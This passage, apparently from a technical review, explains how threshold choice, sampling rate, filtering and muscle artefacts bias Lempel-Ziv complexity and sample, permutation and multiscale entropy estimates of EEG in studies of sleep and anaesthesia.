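The threshold determines the share of ones, which limits the entropy rate. Knowing the earlier symbols can only reduce the uncertainty about the next symbol, so the entropy rate can't exceed the entropy of single symbols. If 20% of the symbols are ones, the limit is 0.72 bits per symbol. With a threshold at the median, the limit is 1 bit, unless many samples equal the median.

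When analysts threshold the voltage, the mean and median are usually close, because most EEG filters remove the constant part of the signal and the remaining voltages lie fairly evenly around zero. They differ when waves are lopsided, with sharp peaks on one side and shallow troughs on the other. The Hilbert amplitude is always lopsided because it can't fall below zero, but for Gaussian noise the choice of threshold hardly matters. The amplitude then follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose mean is 6% higher than its median, and e^(−π/4), or 46%, of samples lie above the mean. Switching from the mean to the median therefore changes only about 4% of the symbols, and the limit on the entropy rate is 0.99 bits with the mean.

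Bursts and artefacts make the thresholds diverge. The following table gives results for a ten-second epoch with a background of Gaussian noise and the mean amplitude as the threshold.

| Content of the epoch | Share of ones | Limit on the entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 46% | 0.99 |
| Background, with bursts ten times as strong for one second in total | 15% | 0.61 |
| Background, with an artefact a hundred times as strong for a tenth of a second | 5% | 0.30 |

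In both of the lower rows, the mean amplitude is almost twice that of the background alone, and most of the background falls below it. The median barely moves, and half of the symbols remain ones. Aboy and colleagues give this robustness to outliers as the usual reason for choosing the median. A drawback is that the median always makes half of the symbols ones, so a channel that is silent except for one short burst gives a string that mostly encodes small fluctuations in the silence.

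*Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* used the mean Hilbert amplitude of each channel and trial as the threshold, then divided the complexity by the entropy of single symbols to correct for the share of ones. The researchers tested the correction on random strings with different shares of ones and got the expected value of 1. The correction removes the limit in the table's last column, but it can't recover what the threshold discarded. In the epoch with the artefact, the threshold turned all but the largest background fluctuations into zeros.

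Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, tested the choice of threshold on recordings from 30 healthy volunteers anaesthetised for three hours. They computed joint LZ from 21 channels in four-second windows, using the mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold. LZ fell by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.29) between rest with closed eyes and the end of the anaesthesia, then returned to its starting level just before the volunteers regained consciousness. Other thresholds gave similar changes between states.

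This is good evidence that the contrast between waking and deep anaesthesia doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though two features of the study made agreement more likely. First, Mashour and colleagues divided each count by the average for 50 shuffled versions in which every channel kept its number of ones, which removed most of the effect of that number. Second, they avoided stretches with burst suppression, a pattern of deep anaesthesia in which strong bursts alternate with near silence. Six participants showed this pattern in the period of interest, so the team used other stretches from their recordings. The mean and the median differ most in this kind of signal, so the result doesn't extend to recordings that include it, or to comparisons with much smaller differences.

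### Several amplitude levels

More thresholds preserve more of the signal. With three thresholds, each sample becomes one of four symbols, and the string shows whether a wave was large or small. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend using several levels to retain information that two levels lose. *Hierarchical Bidirectional Transition Dispersion Entropy-based Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024), a paper on detecting faults in machine bearings, uses a larger set of symbols for the same reason.

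The logistic map, used above to test LZ against a known entropy rate, shows how a single threshold can fail. In one common form, the next x is kx(1 − x), where k is a constant. As k increases, the sequence settles on one value, then alternates between two, then cycles through four, and becomes chaotic at about k = 3.57. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches*, by Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti, shows that a threshold of 0.5 misses the change from one value to two. Up to k = 3.237, both of the alternating values lie above 0.5, so the string consists only of ones, as it does when the sequence is constant. A threshold of 2/3 detects this change but not the later ones. In the cycle of four, values above and below 2/3 still alternate, so the string is the same as for the cycle of two.

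Additional levels help only if they lie where the signal varies. Zozor and colleagues also analysed a three-minute recording of an epileptic seizure from one electrode over the right side of one patient's head, sampled at 102.4 Hz. They computed LZ in sliding windows of ten seconds (1,024 samples) with 2, 4, 8 and 16 amplitude levels. LZ showed no change with any of these, although the seizure began at 80 seconds and ended at 155 seconds with an abrupt drop in the size of the waves. When they instead used symbols for the rank order of four successive samples, LZ changed at the start and end of the seizure and at two transitions in between.

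This result is limited evidence about the usual binarization, because the team did not test a mean or median threshold. They spaced the levels evenly between the smallest and largest voltage in each window. With two levels, the threshold is the midpoint between these extremes, so two samples out of 1,024 determine it. With sixteen levels, one very large wave can leave most of the other samples in a few middle levels. Spacing the levels so that each contains the same number of samples would avoid the problem, as the median does for two symbols.

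The divisor also depends on the size of the alphabet. For α symbols it is N/log_α N, which is 4 times as large for 16 symbols as for two. The resulting value shows how close the string comes to randomness for that alphabet, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to an entropy rate of about 0.5 bits per symbol with two symbols and about 2 bits per symbol with 16.

### Rank-order symbols

Permutation LZ applies the pattern count to rank orders instead of amplitude levels. In the run of samples 9, 4, 7 and 3, the smallest is the fourth, followed by the second, the third and the first, so the symbol is (4, 2, 3, 1). The next run starts one sample later. A run of four samples has 24 possible orders. The analyst doesn't need to choose a threshold but must set the length of the runs and the delay, which is the distance between the samples in a run.

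Permutation entropy uses the same symbols but depends only on how often each occurs, whereas permutation LZ also depends on the order in which they occur. For example, with runs of two samples, a signal that alternates between two values rises as often as it falls, as does random noise. The two signals therefore have the same permutation entropy, but permutation LZ counts only three patterns in the alternating one.

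Rank orders depend on local changes rather than the signal's level, which gives fast activity more influence. In the earlier example, the 50-microvolt slow wave changes by at most 1.3 microvolts between samples at 250 Hz. The ripple is a tenth of the size but changes by up to 2.5 microvolts, so it largely determines whether the signal is rising or falling, even though it had almost no effect on the string from the voltage threshold.

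Fast noise gains influence in the same way. A 1 microvolt disturbance at 100 Hz changes by up to 1.9 microvolts between samples, more than the slow wave does. This emphasis on fast activity may be useful if a change of state affects fast rhythms, but harmful if the change affects muscle tension. A longer delay shifts the emphasis back towards slower activity.

Equal values also make samples difficult to rank. Recording equipment rounds voltages, so neighbouring samples of a weak signal can be identical. Pregowska (2026) raises the same issue for thermal images, where limited resolution and sensor noise produce many nearly equal neighbours. The order then depends on noise or on a convention in the software. Zozor and colleagues rank the earlier of two equal samples lower, and they treat values as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. In the logistic map, small fluctuations hid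 the change from settling on one value to alternating between two until they set this tolerance to 0.001.

Permutation LZ also has an unusual scale because successive runs overlap. With runs of four and a delay of one, each symbol fixes the order of the first three samples in the next run, so only 4 of the 24 symbols can follow. The entropy rate therefore can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits per symbol, but the divisor for 24 symbols is based on log₂ 24 = 4.58. In a very long record, even pure noise would score at most 0.44. Shorter records score higher, and some researchers use other divisors, so a value from permutation LZ can't be compared with one from a binary string.

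Comparisons between states seem less sensitive to the choice of symbols. Mateos and colleagues found a drop in complexity during deep sleep with permutation LZ, and the drop also appears with binary symbols. Smaller differences can depend on the symbols, as they did in Liu and colleagues' study of brain-injured patients.

### Microstate labels

The rules so far turn each channel into symbols separately, whereas microstate analysis gives the whole scalp one symbol at each moment. *EEG microstate syntax analysis* (Haydock, Kadir and colleagues, 2025) describes microstates as "quasi-stable" periods in the distribution of electrical potential over the scalp. The analyst groups maps of scalp voltage into a few typical ones, often four, and labels each moment with the letter of the typical map it most resembles. The string records the spatial pattern but not its strength. Most studies of resting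 EEG also ignore polarity, so a map gets the same letter when plus and minus are swapped.

The complexity of a string of EEG microstate labels depends on whether the analyst writes one letter per sample or one per state. A microstate typically lasts somewhat less than a tenth of a second. If each lasts 80 milliseconds, writing one letter per sample at 250 Hz turns a ten-second epoch into 2,500 letters in runs of about 20, and LZ complexity largely reflects how long the states last. Writing one letter per state gives only 125 letters, and LZ complexity reflects the order of the states. No letter can then follow itself, so with four labels the entropy rate is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per letter. A string of 125 letters is also too short for a reliable estimate of that rate.

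Haydock and colleagues distinguish three types of microstate sequence so that researchers can tell which studies are comparable. They also recommend comparing microstate results with the continuous signal. The number of maps and the method of grouping them also affect the string. A change in LZ may come from a change in how well the maps fit the recording.

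## Sampling rate, filtering and artefact removal

Normalised LZ estimates how uncertain the next sample is, so it depends on the sampling rate, which sets the time between samples. Filters and artefact removal also affect it, because they determine which fluctuations reach the threshold.

### One signal at four sampling rates

Suppose a Gaussian signal's autocorrelation decays exponentially, and neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 at 250 Hz, where they are 4 milliseconds apart. At 500 Hz they are 2 milliseconds apart, and their correlation is √0.9, or about 0.95.

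Thresholding the signal at its mean weakens this correlation. If neighbouring samples have correlation ρ, their symbols have correlation

ρₛ = (2/π) arcsin ρ

which is 0.71 for ρ = 0.9. The symbol then switches between neighbouring samples with probability (1 − 0.71)/2, or about 14%. Someone who knows only the last symbol faces an uncertainty of 0.59 bits about the next one. Knowing more of the past can only reduce that uncertainty, so the entropy rate is at most 0.59 bits per sample.

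| Sampling rate | Correlation between neighbouring samples | Chance of a switch | Limit per sample | Limit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 0.77 | 22% | 0.76 bits | 76 bits |
| 250 Hz | 0.90 | 14% | 0.59 bits | 148 bits |
| 500 Hz | 0.95 | 10% | 0.48 bits | 238 bits |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.97 | 7% | 0.38 bits | 376 bits |

When the sampling rate rises from 250 to 500 Hz, the limit falls per sample but rises per second, although the signal is the same. Each sample is easier to predict because it follows the previous one sooner. But there are twice as many samples per second, and they locate each threshold crossing more precisely.

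The true entropy rates of any stationary signal with a fixed threshold behave similarly. The 250 Hz string consists of every second symbol of the 500 Hz string, so the 500 Hz string can't have fewer bits per second. It also can't have more bits per sample, because knowing the extra symbols never makes the next one harder to predict. Doubling the sampling rate therefore either leaves the entropy per sample unchanged or lowers it by at most half.

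In *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Spike Trains via Lempel-Ziv Complexity*, Amigó, Szczepański and colleagues (2004) found that shorter time bins raised the entropy estimate per second but lowered it per bin in the impulses of single nerve cells. They wrote 1 for every bin with at least one impulse and divided normalised LZ76 by the bin length. For a cell in the cortex of an anaesthetised cat, stimulated with a periodic current, this gave 43 bits per second with 100 bins per second, 60 with 200 and 67 with 300, or 0.43, 0.30 and 0.22 bits per bin. The three other cells they tabulated followed the same pattern.

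EEG papers report the per-sample value, usually without a unit, and their sampling rates differ widely. *Multidimensional EEG mechanisms and explainable prediction of responsiveness to posterior parietal HD-tDCS*, a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, used 100 Hz. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* used 250 Hz, and the MEG study *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity* used 600 Hz. For the example signal, the limit falls from 0.76 at 100 Hz to 0.45 at 600 Hz, a larger drop than the 0.26 that Mashour and colleagues measured between waking and deep anaesthesia.

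Researchers need to bring recordings to the same sampling rate before comparing them. Multiplying LZ by the sampling rate isn't enough, because the resulting bits per second also depend on the rate. So does the correlation between neighbouring samples, which Montoya and colleagues recommend as a simpler reference measure. Neighbouring samples were 0.5 milliseconds apart in one of their datasets and 2 milliseconds apart in the other, so the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable.

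### Downsampling and the Nyquist limit

A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Faster components appear at false, lower frequencies, an error known as aliasing. For example, if a device takes 100 samples per second, muscle activity at 90 Hz looks exactly like a 10 Hz alpha rhythm, and no later filter can separate the two. Downsampling software therefore removes the fast components with a low-pass filter before it drops any samples.

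Low-pass filtering lowers LZ by making the signal smoother, whereas downsampling raises it by making neighbouring symbols less alike. For noise with equal power at all frequencies below 45 Hz and none above, the entropy rate is at most 0.48 bits per sample when sampled at 500 Hz and at most 0.73 at 250 Hz. At 90 Hz, the samples are independent and the entropy rate is 1 bit per sample.

This example shows that LZ depends on bandwidth as a share of the range below the Nyquist limit, whereas Aboy and colleagues concluded that it mainly measures bandwidth itself. The noise fills 18% of that range at a sampling rate of 500 Hz and all of it at 90 Hz. Liu and colleagues used a 45 Hz limit and a 500 Hz sampling rate, which helps to explain their low values with the median threshold, even for healthy volunteers.

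A high sampling rate can also make states harder to tell apart. *Effects of sampling parameter variation on the complexity analysis of EEG* (2002) reported that lower sampling frequencies distinguished EEGs better, whether the researchers kept the duration or the number of samples constant. But a rate can be too low. Montoya and colleagues point out that a correlated sequence becomes incompressible once the gap between samples exceeds its correlation time. At 10 Hz, the example signal would score close to 1, as would almost any signal with a shorter correlation time. Multiscale entropy uses this dependence on sampling rate by repeating a calculation at increasingly long time steps.

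Changing the sampling rate can reverse which of two states has the higher entropy estimate. González, Cavelli and colleagues (2019), in *Decreased electrocortical temporal complexity distinguishes sleep from wakefulness*, computed permutation entropy from electrodes on the cortex of 12 rats. At 1,024 Hz, it was highest in waking, lower in non-REM sleep and lowest in REM sleep, whereas earlier studies had found higher values in REM than in non-REM sleep. The team then halved the sampling rate repeatedly, down to 64 Hz. Waking stayed highest throughout, but at 256 Hz and below, REM sleep had higher values than non-REM sleep. The earlier studies had used similarly low rates.

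González and colleagues attribute the reversal to frequency content, since REM sleep had more power than non-REM sleep at and below about 120 Hz. Each halving of the sampling rate changed both the frequency content and the time step, so their test can't separate the two effects. They also suggest that muscle activity above 100 Hz may have contributed to the high waking values. Muscle tone is lowest in REM sleep, so the order of the three states at 1,024 Hz is also the order of their muscle tone.

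### What filters do to the count

A high-pass filter removes slow components. In the earlier example of a slow wave with a ripple, the ripple would then determine every symbol. Fast activity in real EEG is irregular, so the filter raises LZ, especially in states with strong slow waves. A cutoff set too high can therefore shrink the difference between waking and deep sleep. Some high-pass filtering is still useful, because slow electrode drift can put most of the first half of an epoch above the threshold and most of the second half below it.

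A low-pass filter has the opposite effect. The signal crosses the threshold less often, so LZ falls if the sampling rate stays the same.

Mains interference can raise or lower LZ. Weak interference can raise it by adding crossings when the EEG is near the threshold, while strong interference at 50 Hz can lower it by replacing the EEG's irregular crossings with 100 regular ones per second. Notch filters remove mains interference, but they also remove any brain activity close to the mains frequency.

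These effects are different when the analyst thresholds the Hilbert amplitude. The amplitude follows the differences between the frequencies in the band, so its speed depends on the band's width and not on how high the band lies. In a band from 65 to 175 Hz, the string records how quickly the strength of the gamma activity rises and falls, not the gamma waves themselves. A band of a different width would give a different value even for pure noise, so researchers can compare states within one band but not values between bands. *Study of changes in brain dynamics during sleep cycles in dogs* computed LZ separately for 1 to 16 Hz and 17 to 50 Hz because earlier work had found that differences between sleep states depend on the frequency range.

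### Ketamine and propofol in three frequency ranges

Studies using scalp EEG without the frequencies above 55 Hz disagreed about whether ketamine anaesthesia lowers complexity in people. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* therefore analysed recordings from electrodes implanted in rats, which also captured higher frequencies. Eight rats had received one injection of ketamine and eight a 75-minute infusion of propofol.

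The recordings came from frontal and parietal cortex at 1,000 Hz. The team used the same threshold, epoch length and type of divisor as Schartner and colleagues' propofol study, and computed LZ in the bands 0.5–175 Hz, 0.5–55 Hz and 65–175 Hz. The table compares LZ under anaesthesia with LZ in the same rats when awake.

| Drug and site | 0.5 to 175 Hz | 0.5 to 55 Hz | 65 to 175 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
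| Ketamine, frontal | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| Ketamine, parietal | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| Propofol, frontal | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Propofol, parietal | Lower | Lower | No significant difference |

With a 55 Hz limit, ketamine had no significant effect at either site, and propofol lost its frontal effect. With eight rats per drug, the study may have missed a modest drop. But the ketamine result could plausibly explain why some of the human studies reported preserved complexity.

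The filter also affected the results for recovery from ketamine. In the full range and below 55 Hz, LZ was already higher than in normal waking before the rats regained the righting reflex, the ability to turn over onto their feet. It rose further once the reflex returned, when the rats were hyperactive, unsteady and running in circles. From 65 to 175 Hz, LZ at these stages did not differ significantly from waking. The results below 55 Hz are a serious problem for reading raw LZ as a level of consciousness, because raw LZ did not drop significantly during ketamine anaesthesia and rose above waking levels while the rats still couldn't right themselves.

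The team then divided LZ by the value for phase-randomised signals, which removes the effect of the power spectrum. With this divisor, ketamine anaesthesia lowered complexity in all three ranges and at both sites. Propofol lowered it at both sites in the full range and below 55 Hz, but still not from 65 to 175 Hz. No value during emergence from either drug remained above the waking level. Ketamine lowered complexity between 0.5 and 55 Hz only with the phase-randomised divisor, although the paper's closing summary reports a decrease in that range for both drugs.

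Muscle activity might explain part of the ketamine effect above 65 Hz, since the rats moved when awake and lay still under the drug. The propofol results count against this, because those rats also lost the righting reflex but their LZ in the same range did not fall significantly.

### Muscle activity and other artefacts

Muscles in the forehead, jaw and neck add a fast, irregular signal to scalp EEG, which raises LZ. These muscles relax in sleep and under anaesthesia, so LZ can fall when a person loses consciousness even if the complexity of their brain activity stays the same. Averaging over more epochs doesn't remove this confound, because the artefact changes with the person's state.

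In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade*, Halder, Juel and colleagues separated the effect of paralysis from that of sedation. They recorded six healthy volunteers in normal waking, awake under a muscle-blocking drug, and deeply sedated with propofol under a muscle-blocking drug. Average LZ was 0.84, 0.62 and 0.55 respectively. About three quarters of the total drop thus appeared with paralysis alone, and the further drop with sedation wasn't statistically significant.

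The researchers also trained a classifier to separate normal waking from sedation using five-second epochs, then tested it on epochs from volunteers who were awake but paralysed. It labelled none of these epochs as aware when it used LZ, 3% when it used permutation entropy, and 93% when it used the power of the alpha rhythm. The 95% confidence interval for LZ reached 39% because there were only six volunteers. The failures matter in surgery because anaesthetists use muscle-blocking drugs in 62% of general anaesthetics, according to figures that Halder and colleagues cite, and a paralysed patient who wakes up can't signal it.

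The drop seems to have come from muscles rather than from an effect of paralysis on the brain, because the power spectra of the two waking conditions were very similar below 15 Hz and LZ fell most at the electrodes near large muscles. The comparison with sedation is weaker because the doses were lower than for surgery and the team couldn't confirm that the sedated volunteers were unresponsive, although none remembered anything afterwards.

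These results don't mean that muscle activity explains every drop in LZ. Intracranial recordings pick up much less of it, and Chang and colleagues still found lower complexity during sleep in those recordings. But when scalp EEG includes high frequencies, the size of a drop between waking and anaesthesia is poor evidence about the brain unless the researchers have accounted for muscle activity.

A low-pass filter removes only part of the muscle artefact. According to *ICA-S3M*, a 2026 paper on automatic artefact removal, muscle activity extends from below 10 Hz to beyond 200 Hz, overlapping with most of the EEG. Halder and colleagues also tried LZ on the beta band alone, and the classifier then recognised 64% of the awake, paralysed epochs. That is better than none, but the confidence interval ran from 19% to 81%. LZ of the theta band couldn't distinguish any of the three conditions. Removing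 the muscle frequencies can therefore also remove the difference that researchers are looking for, as a 55 Hz limit did for raw LZ in the rats given ketamine.

Discarding contaminated stretches tends to remove more of the waking data and keep its calmest parts, because people move and blink more when awake. Studies also differ in how they treat the gaps. The propofol team joined the remaining stretches together, whereas *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* built ten-second epochs only from consecutive clean data. To limit the influence of outliers, it then used only LZ values between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This protects the average from missed artefacts, but it also removes any genuine short episodes of very high or low complexity.

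ICA keeps the affected stretches and removes components instead. It assumes that each channel is a linear mixture of sources (*Quantitative electroencephalography as a next-generation tool in neurodiagnostics*). If a component contains both muscle and brain activity, rejecting it removes some of each. Waking recordings usually contain more muscle components, so an analyst who cleans each state separately may remove more components from waking recordings than from those under anaesthesia. Joint LZ is especially vulnerable to component removal because removing 20 components from 60 channels leaves only 40 independent signals, which makes the channels partly predictable from one another.

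Fitting one set of components to all states together and removing the same ones from each avoids this imbalance. Reporting LZ before and after cleaning would show how much of a difference between states depends on the cleaning. Recordings like those of Halder and colleagues allow a stricter test, because successful cleaning should bring waking LZ values with and without paralysis close together.

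## Bias in sample, permutation and multiscale entropy

Many EEG studies report an entropy instead of LZ or alongside it. Sample entropy and permutation entropy estimate how hard a signal is to predict, and multiscale entropy repeats the sample-entropy calculation on increasingly smoothed copies of the signal. These measures don't reduce the signal to zeros and ones, so they don't need a threshold for doing so. But they have other settings, and short records, outliers and sampling rates affect each measure differently.

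### Sample entropy

To compute sample entropy, the analyst chooses a length m, usually 2, and a tolerance r. Two stretches of m samples match if no sample in one differs by more than r from the corresponding sample in the other. B is the number of matching pairs of stretches, and A is the number of those pairs that still match when both stretches are one sample longer. Richman, Lake and Moorman (2004), in *Sample Entropy*, define

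SampEn = −ln(A/B)

In a regular signal nearly all matches continue, so A/B is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

Take the ten samples 1, 6, 3, 1, 6, 4, 1, 6, 9, 1, with m = 2 and r = 1. The sequence (1, 6) occurs three times, which gives three matching pairs. (6, 3) also matches (6, 4), and (3, 1) matches (4, 1), so B is 5. The three occurrences of (1, 6) are followed by 3, 4 and 9. Only 3 and 4 are within the tolerance of each other, so one of these three pairs still matches when extended. The other two pairs are followed by identical values and also still match, so A is 3 and the sample entropy is −ln(3/5) = 0.51.

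With so few matches, one more continuing match would have changed the result to 0.22, and one fewer to 0.92. Real recordings contain far more matches, but the number falls quickly as records get shorter or m gets larger. In white noise, samples are independent, so the sample entropy is −ln of the probability that two samples lie within r of each other. For Gaussian white noise and a tolerance r of 0.15 standard deviations, that probability is 8.4% and the entropy is 2.47, so each increase of m by one leaves about 8.4% of the matches.

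| Samples | m | Expected B | Expected A | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (30 s at 250 Hz) | 2 | 200,000 | 17,000 | 0.007 |
| 375 | 2 | 500 | 42 | 0.15 |
| 375 | 3 | 42 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

These errors are calculated as if all pairs were independent. Richman and colleagues add a correction for pairs that share samples, which usually makes the error larger. EEG is more regular than white noise, so it gives more matches from the same number of samples.

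A larger m uses more of the past to predict the next sample, and a smaller r distinguishes finer detail, but both changes reduce the number of matches. If r is smaller than the measurement noise, even true repetitions fail to match. Richman and colleagues therefore choose m with an autoregressive model, which predicts each sample from the preceding ones, and then choose r to keep the relative error of the estimate small. They found no reason to expect one choice of m and r to suit all data.

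The value for a given signal also depends on the tolerance, r. White noise has a value of 2.47 when r is 0.15 standard deviations, 2.19 at 0.2 and 1.29 at 0.5. The three multiscale EEG studies discussed below each use a different one of these tolerances, so their values aren't comparable.

The effect of record length depends on the signal, as it does for LZ. In *Multiscale entropy analysis of biological signals*, Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2005) compared simulations with theoretical values. With 1,000 samples, the error was under 1% for white noise but about 12% for 1/f noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency. EEG resembles 1/f noise more closely than white noise. Costa and colleagues warn that the ranking of two signals by entropy may change at a very different record length.

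At a high sampling rate, the signal hardly moves between samples, so a stretch that starts one sample later than another nearly always matches it, and the match nearly always continues. Such pairs lower the entropy without indicating that the signal repeats itself. Richman and colleagues suggest discarding overlapping pairs, which removes only about 1% of all pairs for 375 samples and m = 2. Another option is to put a delay between the samples within each stretch.

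### Outliers and self-matches

Analysts usually set the tolerance r as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation (SD), so that amplifying the signal doesn't change its entropy. This makes the tolerance sensitive to outliers. The SD of the ten samples above is 2.71, so the tolerance of 1 was 0.37 SD. If the 9 becomes 90, the SD rises to 26.1 and the tolerance to 9.6, and all the other samples lie within the tolerance of one another. There are then 21 matches, of which 15 continue, and the entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.34.

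Costa and colleagues found the same effect in a record of heartbeat intervals. Fifteen outliers, 0.05% of the data, raised the standard deviation by about 44% and lowered the entropy. When they calculated the tolerance without the outliers but left them in the record, the entropy returned to its normal value.

In an epoch of white noise, a burst ten times as strong as the background and lasting 1% of the epoch would raise the SD by 41%. With r set at 0.2 SD, the entropy would drop from 2.19 to 1.84. Large movement artefacts are more common in waking, so they may lower the waking value and hide part of a real difference from sleep or anaesthesia. Fast muscle activity raises the entropy because it makes the signal less predictable.

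Approximate entropy, an older version of sample entropy that Pincus introduced in 1991, counts every stretch as a match for itself to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a stretch has no other match. It averages the logarithms over all stretches, whereas sample entropy adds up the matches before taking the logarithm. For the ten samples above, approximate entropy is about 0.24, less than half the sample entropy. Self-matches lower the estimate. For example, the stretch 6, 9 occurs once and matches only itself, both before and after one sample is added, so it contributes 0, as if the signal were perfectly predictable there.

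Self-matches make up a larger share of all matches in short and irregular records, so approximate entropy is too low for those records. Richman and colleagues found that sample entropy preserves the ranking of signals more often than approximate entropy, whose defenders argue that the bias leaves the ranking unchanged. Fuzzy entropy addresses a different weakness, the all-or-nothing tolerance threshold. It gives a pair of stretches less weight the more their values differ, so a tiny change in one sample can't turn a full match into none.

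### Permutation entropy

Sample entropy compares the amplitudes of samples, and fluctuations much smaller than the tolerance r hardly affect it. *EEG Based Monitoring of General Anesthesia* therefore likens the tolerance to a low-pass filter and the rank orders used in permutation entropy to a high-pass filter.

Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of those rank orders. With runs of m samples, called order m, there are m! possible patterns, and

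H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs with pattern i. Dividing by the maximum, ln m!, puts the value between 0 and 1. Franka, Edthofer and colleagues (2023), in *An in-depth analysis of parameter settings and probability distributions of specific ordinal*, patterns, use the series 9, 7, 12, 53, 68, 2 as an example. With order 3, its four runs have the ranks 213, 123, 123 and 231. One pattern has a share of one half and two have a share of one quarter, so H is 1.04 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The maximum is ln 6 = 1.79, which gives a normalised value of 0.58.

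In a finite record, some patterns turn up too often by chance and others not at all. This makes the observed pattern frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities, which lowers the entropy estimate. For N independent draws from K possible patterns, the estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) on average.

| Order | Patterns | Maximum (nats) | Shortfall, 1,000 samples | Shortfall, 7,500 samples |
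|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 24 | 3.18 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 120 | 4.79 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 6.58 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The formula fails for 1,000 samples at order 7, which has 5,040 possible patterns. The record contains only 994 runs of seven consecutive samples, so the estimated entropy can't exceed ln 994 = 6.90, while the maximum for 5,040 patterns is ln 5,040 = 8.53.

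The figure of 0.36 for order 6 is only a first approximation. The exact average shortfall for independent, equally common patterns is about 0.42, and the runs aren't independent, because neighbouring runs share five of their six samples. Smooth signals also use fewer patterns, so their shortfall is smaller. The bias therefore tends to lower the entropy of an irregular signal more than that of a regular one, and so to shrink the difference between them.

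Simulations by Franka and colleagues fit this account. The simulations compared white noise with two kinds of noise with progressively less power at high frequencies. With 500 samples, the differences in normalised entropy increased up to order 5, then shrank at orders 6 and 7. With 5,000 or 50,000 samples, the differences kept increasing through order 7.

Mateos and colleagues computed permutation entropy up to order 6 from seizure windows of 625 samples. At order 6, white noise would average about 0.90 in windows this short, instead of 1. This bias mainly lowers estimates for irregular signals, so it probably made the drop during seizures look smaller than it was and is unlikely to explain the drop itself.

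Equal samples, or ties, can also lower permutation entropy. If the software ranks the earlier of two equal samples lower, it counts a flat stretch as rising, and the surplus of rising patterns lowers the entropy. Franka and colleagues follow the usual assumption that ties are too rare in EEG to matter. This is reasonable for a strong signal with fine amplitude resolution, but ties become more common as the sampling rate rises or the signal weakens. Reporting the share of ties would show whether they matter.

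### Delay, sampling rate and the power spectrum

Researchers also choose different delays between the samples in a run. In their anaesthesia study, Mashour and colleagues used order 5 with a delay of 4 and tested other settings, while Franka and colleagues kept the delay at 1. At 250 Hz, a run of five samples spans 16 milliseconds with a delay of 1 and 64 milliseconds with a delay of 4, so the two delays make the measure sensitive to different rhythms.

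Longer delays also act like downsampling without a filter. With a delay of 4 at 250 Hz, a 62.5 Hz rhythm completes exactly one cycle between samples and does not affect their order, while a 60 Hz rhythm looks like one at 2.5 Hz. Franka and colleagues avoided delays above 1 because of such distortions. Removing frequencies above 31.25 Hz before applying the delay would prevent them.

Raising the sampling rate can lower permutation entropy even when it adds no information. Franka and colleagues took 20-second recordings sampled at 100 Hz from volunteers who were awake or anaesthetised with sevoflurane or propofol, then interpolated them to rates of up to 300 Hz. Each extra 100 Hz lowered normalised permutation entropy by 0.12 in waking and 0.10 under anaesthesia. At 100 Hz, their fitted lines give 0.85 for waking and 0.75 for the lighter level of anaesthesia, but at 200 Hz the waking value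 is 0.73. An awake person recorded at 200 Hz could therefore score lower than an anaesthetised person recorded at 100 Hz.

When waking and anaesthetised recordings had the same sampling rate, a randomly chosen waking recording still had an 87 to 88% chance of having higher permutation entropy than one from lighter anaesthesia, at every rate tested. However, permutation entropy didn't reliably separate lighter from deeper anaesthesia, and it was slightly lower in the lighter state. The team attributes this to stronger alpha rhythms, which make the signal more regular.

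For order 3, permutation entropy has a direct link to the power spectrum. Two of the six patterns rise or fall throughout, and the other four contain a peak or trough. In a stationary Gaussian signal, the two monotonic patterns are equally common, and so are the other four. Everything then depends on the share M of monotonic patterns:

H = −M ln(M/2) − (1 − M) ln((1 − M)/4)

For white noise, M is one third and H reaches its maximum of ln 6. Slow signals have fewer peaks and troughs per sample, so M is higher and H is lower. As the sampling rate of a smooth signal rises, almost every run becomes monotonic, and the normalised entropy approaches ln 2/ln 6, or 0.39, regardless of brain state.

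Berger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about EEG in 2017. According to Franka and colleagues, Berger's group showed that fewer zero-crossings can explain the drop in permutation entropy, and so questioned whether it measures complexity. Franka and colleagues add that permutation entropy of order 3 seems to estimate the centre of the weighted power spectrum. In Franka and colleagues' own data, the share of monotonic patterns separated waking from anaesthesia about as well as permutation entropy did, up to order 5. In *Entropy of difference works similarly to permutation entropy*, Edthofer, Ettel and colleagues (2024) found that a measure using only the direction of each change performed similarly on recordings from anaesthesia and sleep. Permutation entropy may still be a good marker of anaesthesia, but at low orders its success is weak evidence that anaesthesia changes anything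 beyond the speed of the signal.

### Multiscale entropy and coarse-graining in time

Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2002), in *Multiscale Entropy Analysis of Complex Physiologic Time Series*, introduced multiscale entropy because single-scale measures gave some diseased heart rhythms higher values than healthy ones. The analyst divides the signal x into successive windows of τ samples and replaces each window with its average:

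yⱼ = (1/τ)(x₍ⱼ₋₁₎τ₊₁ + … + xⱼτ)

The number τ is the scale. Computing sample entropy for each y gives a curve of entropy against scale.

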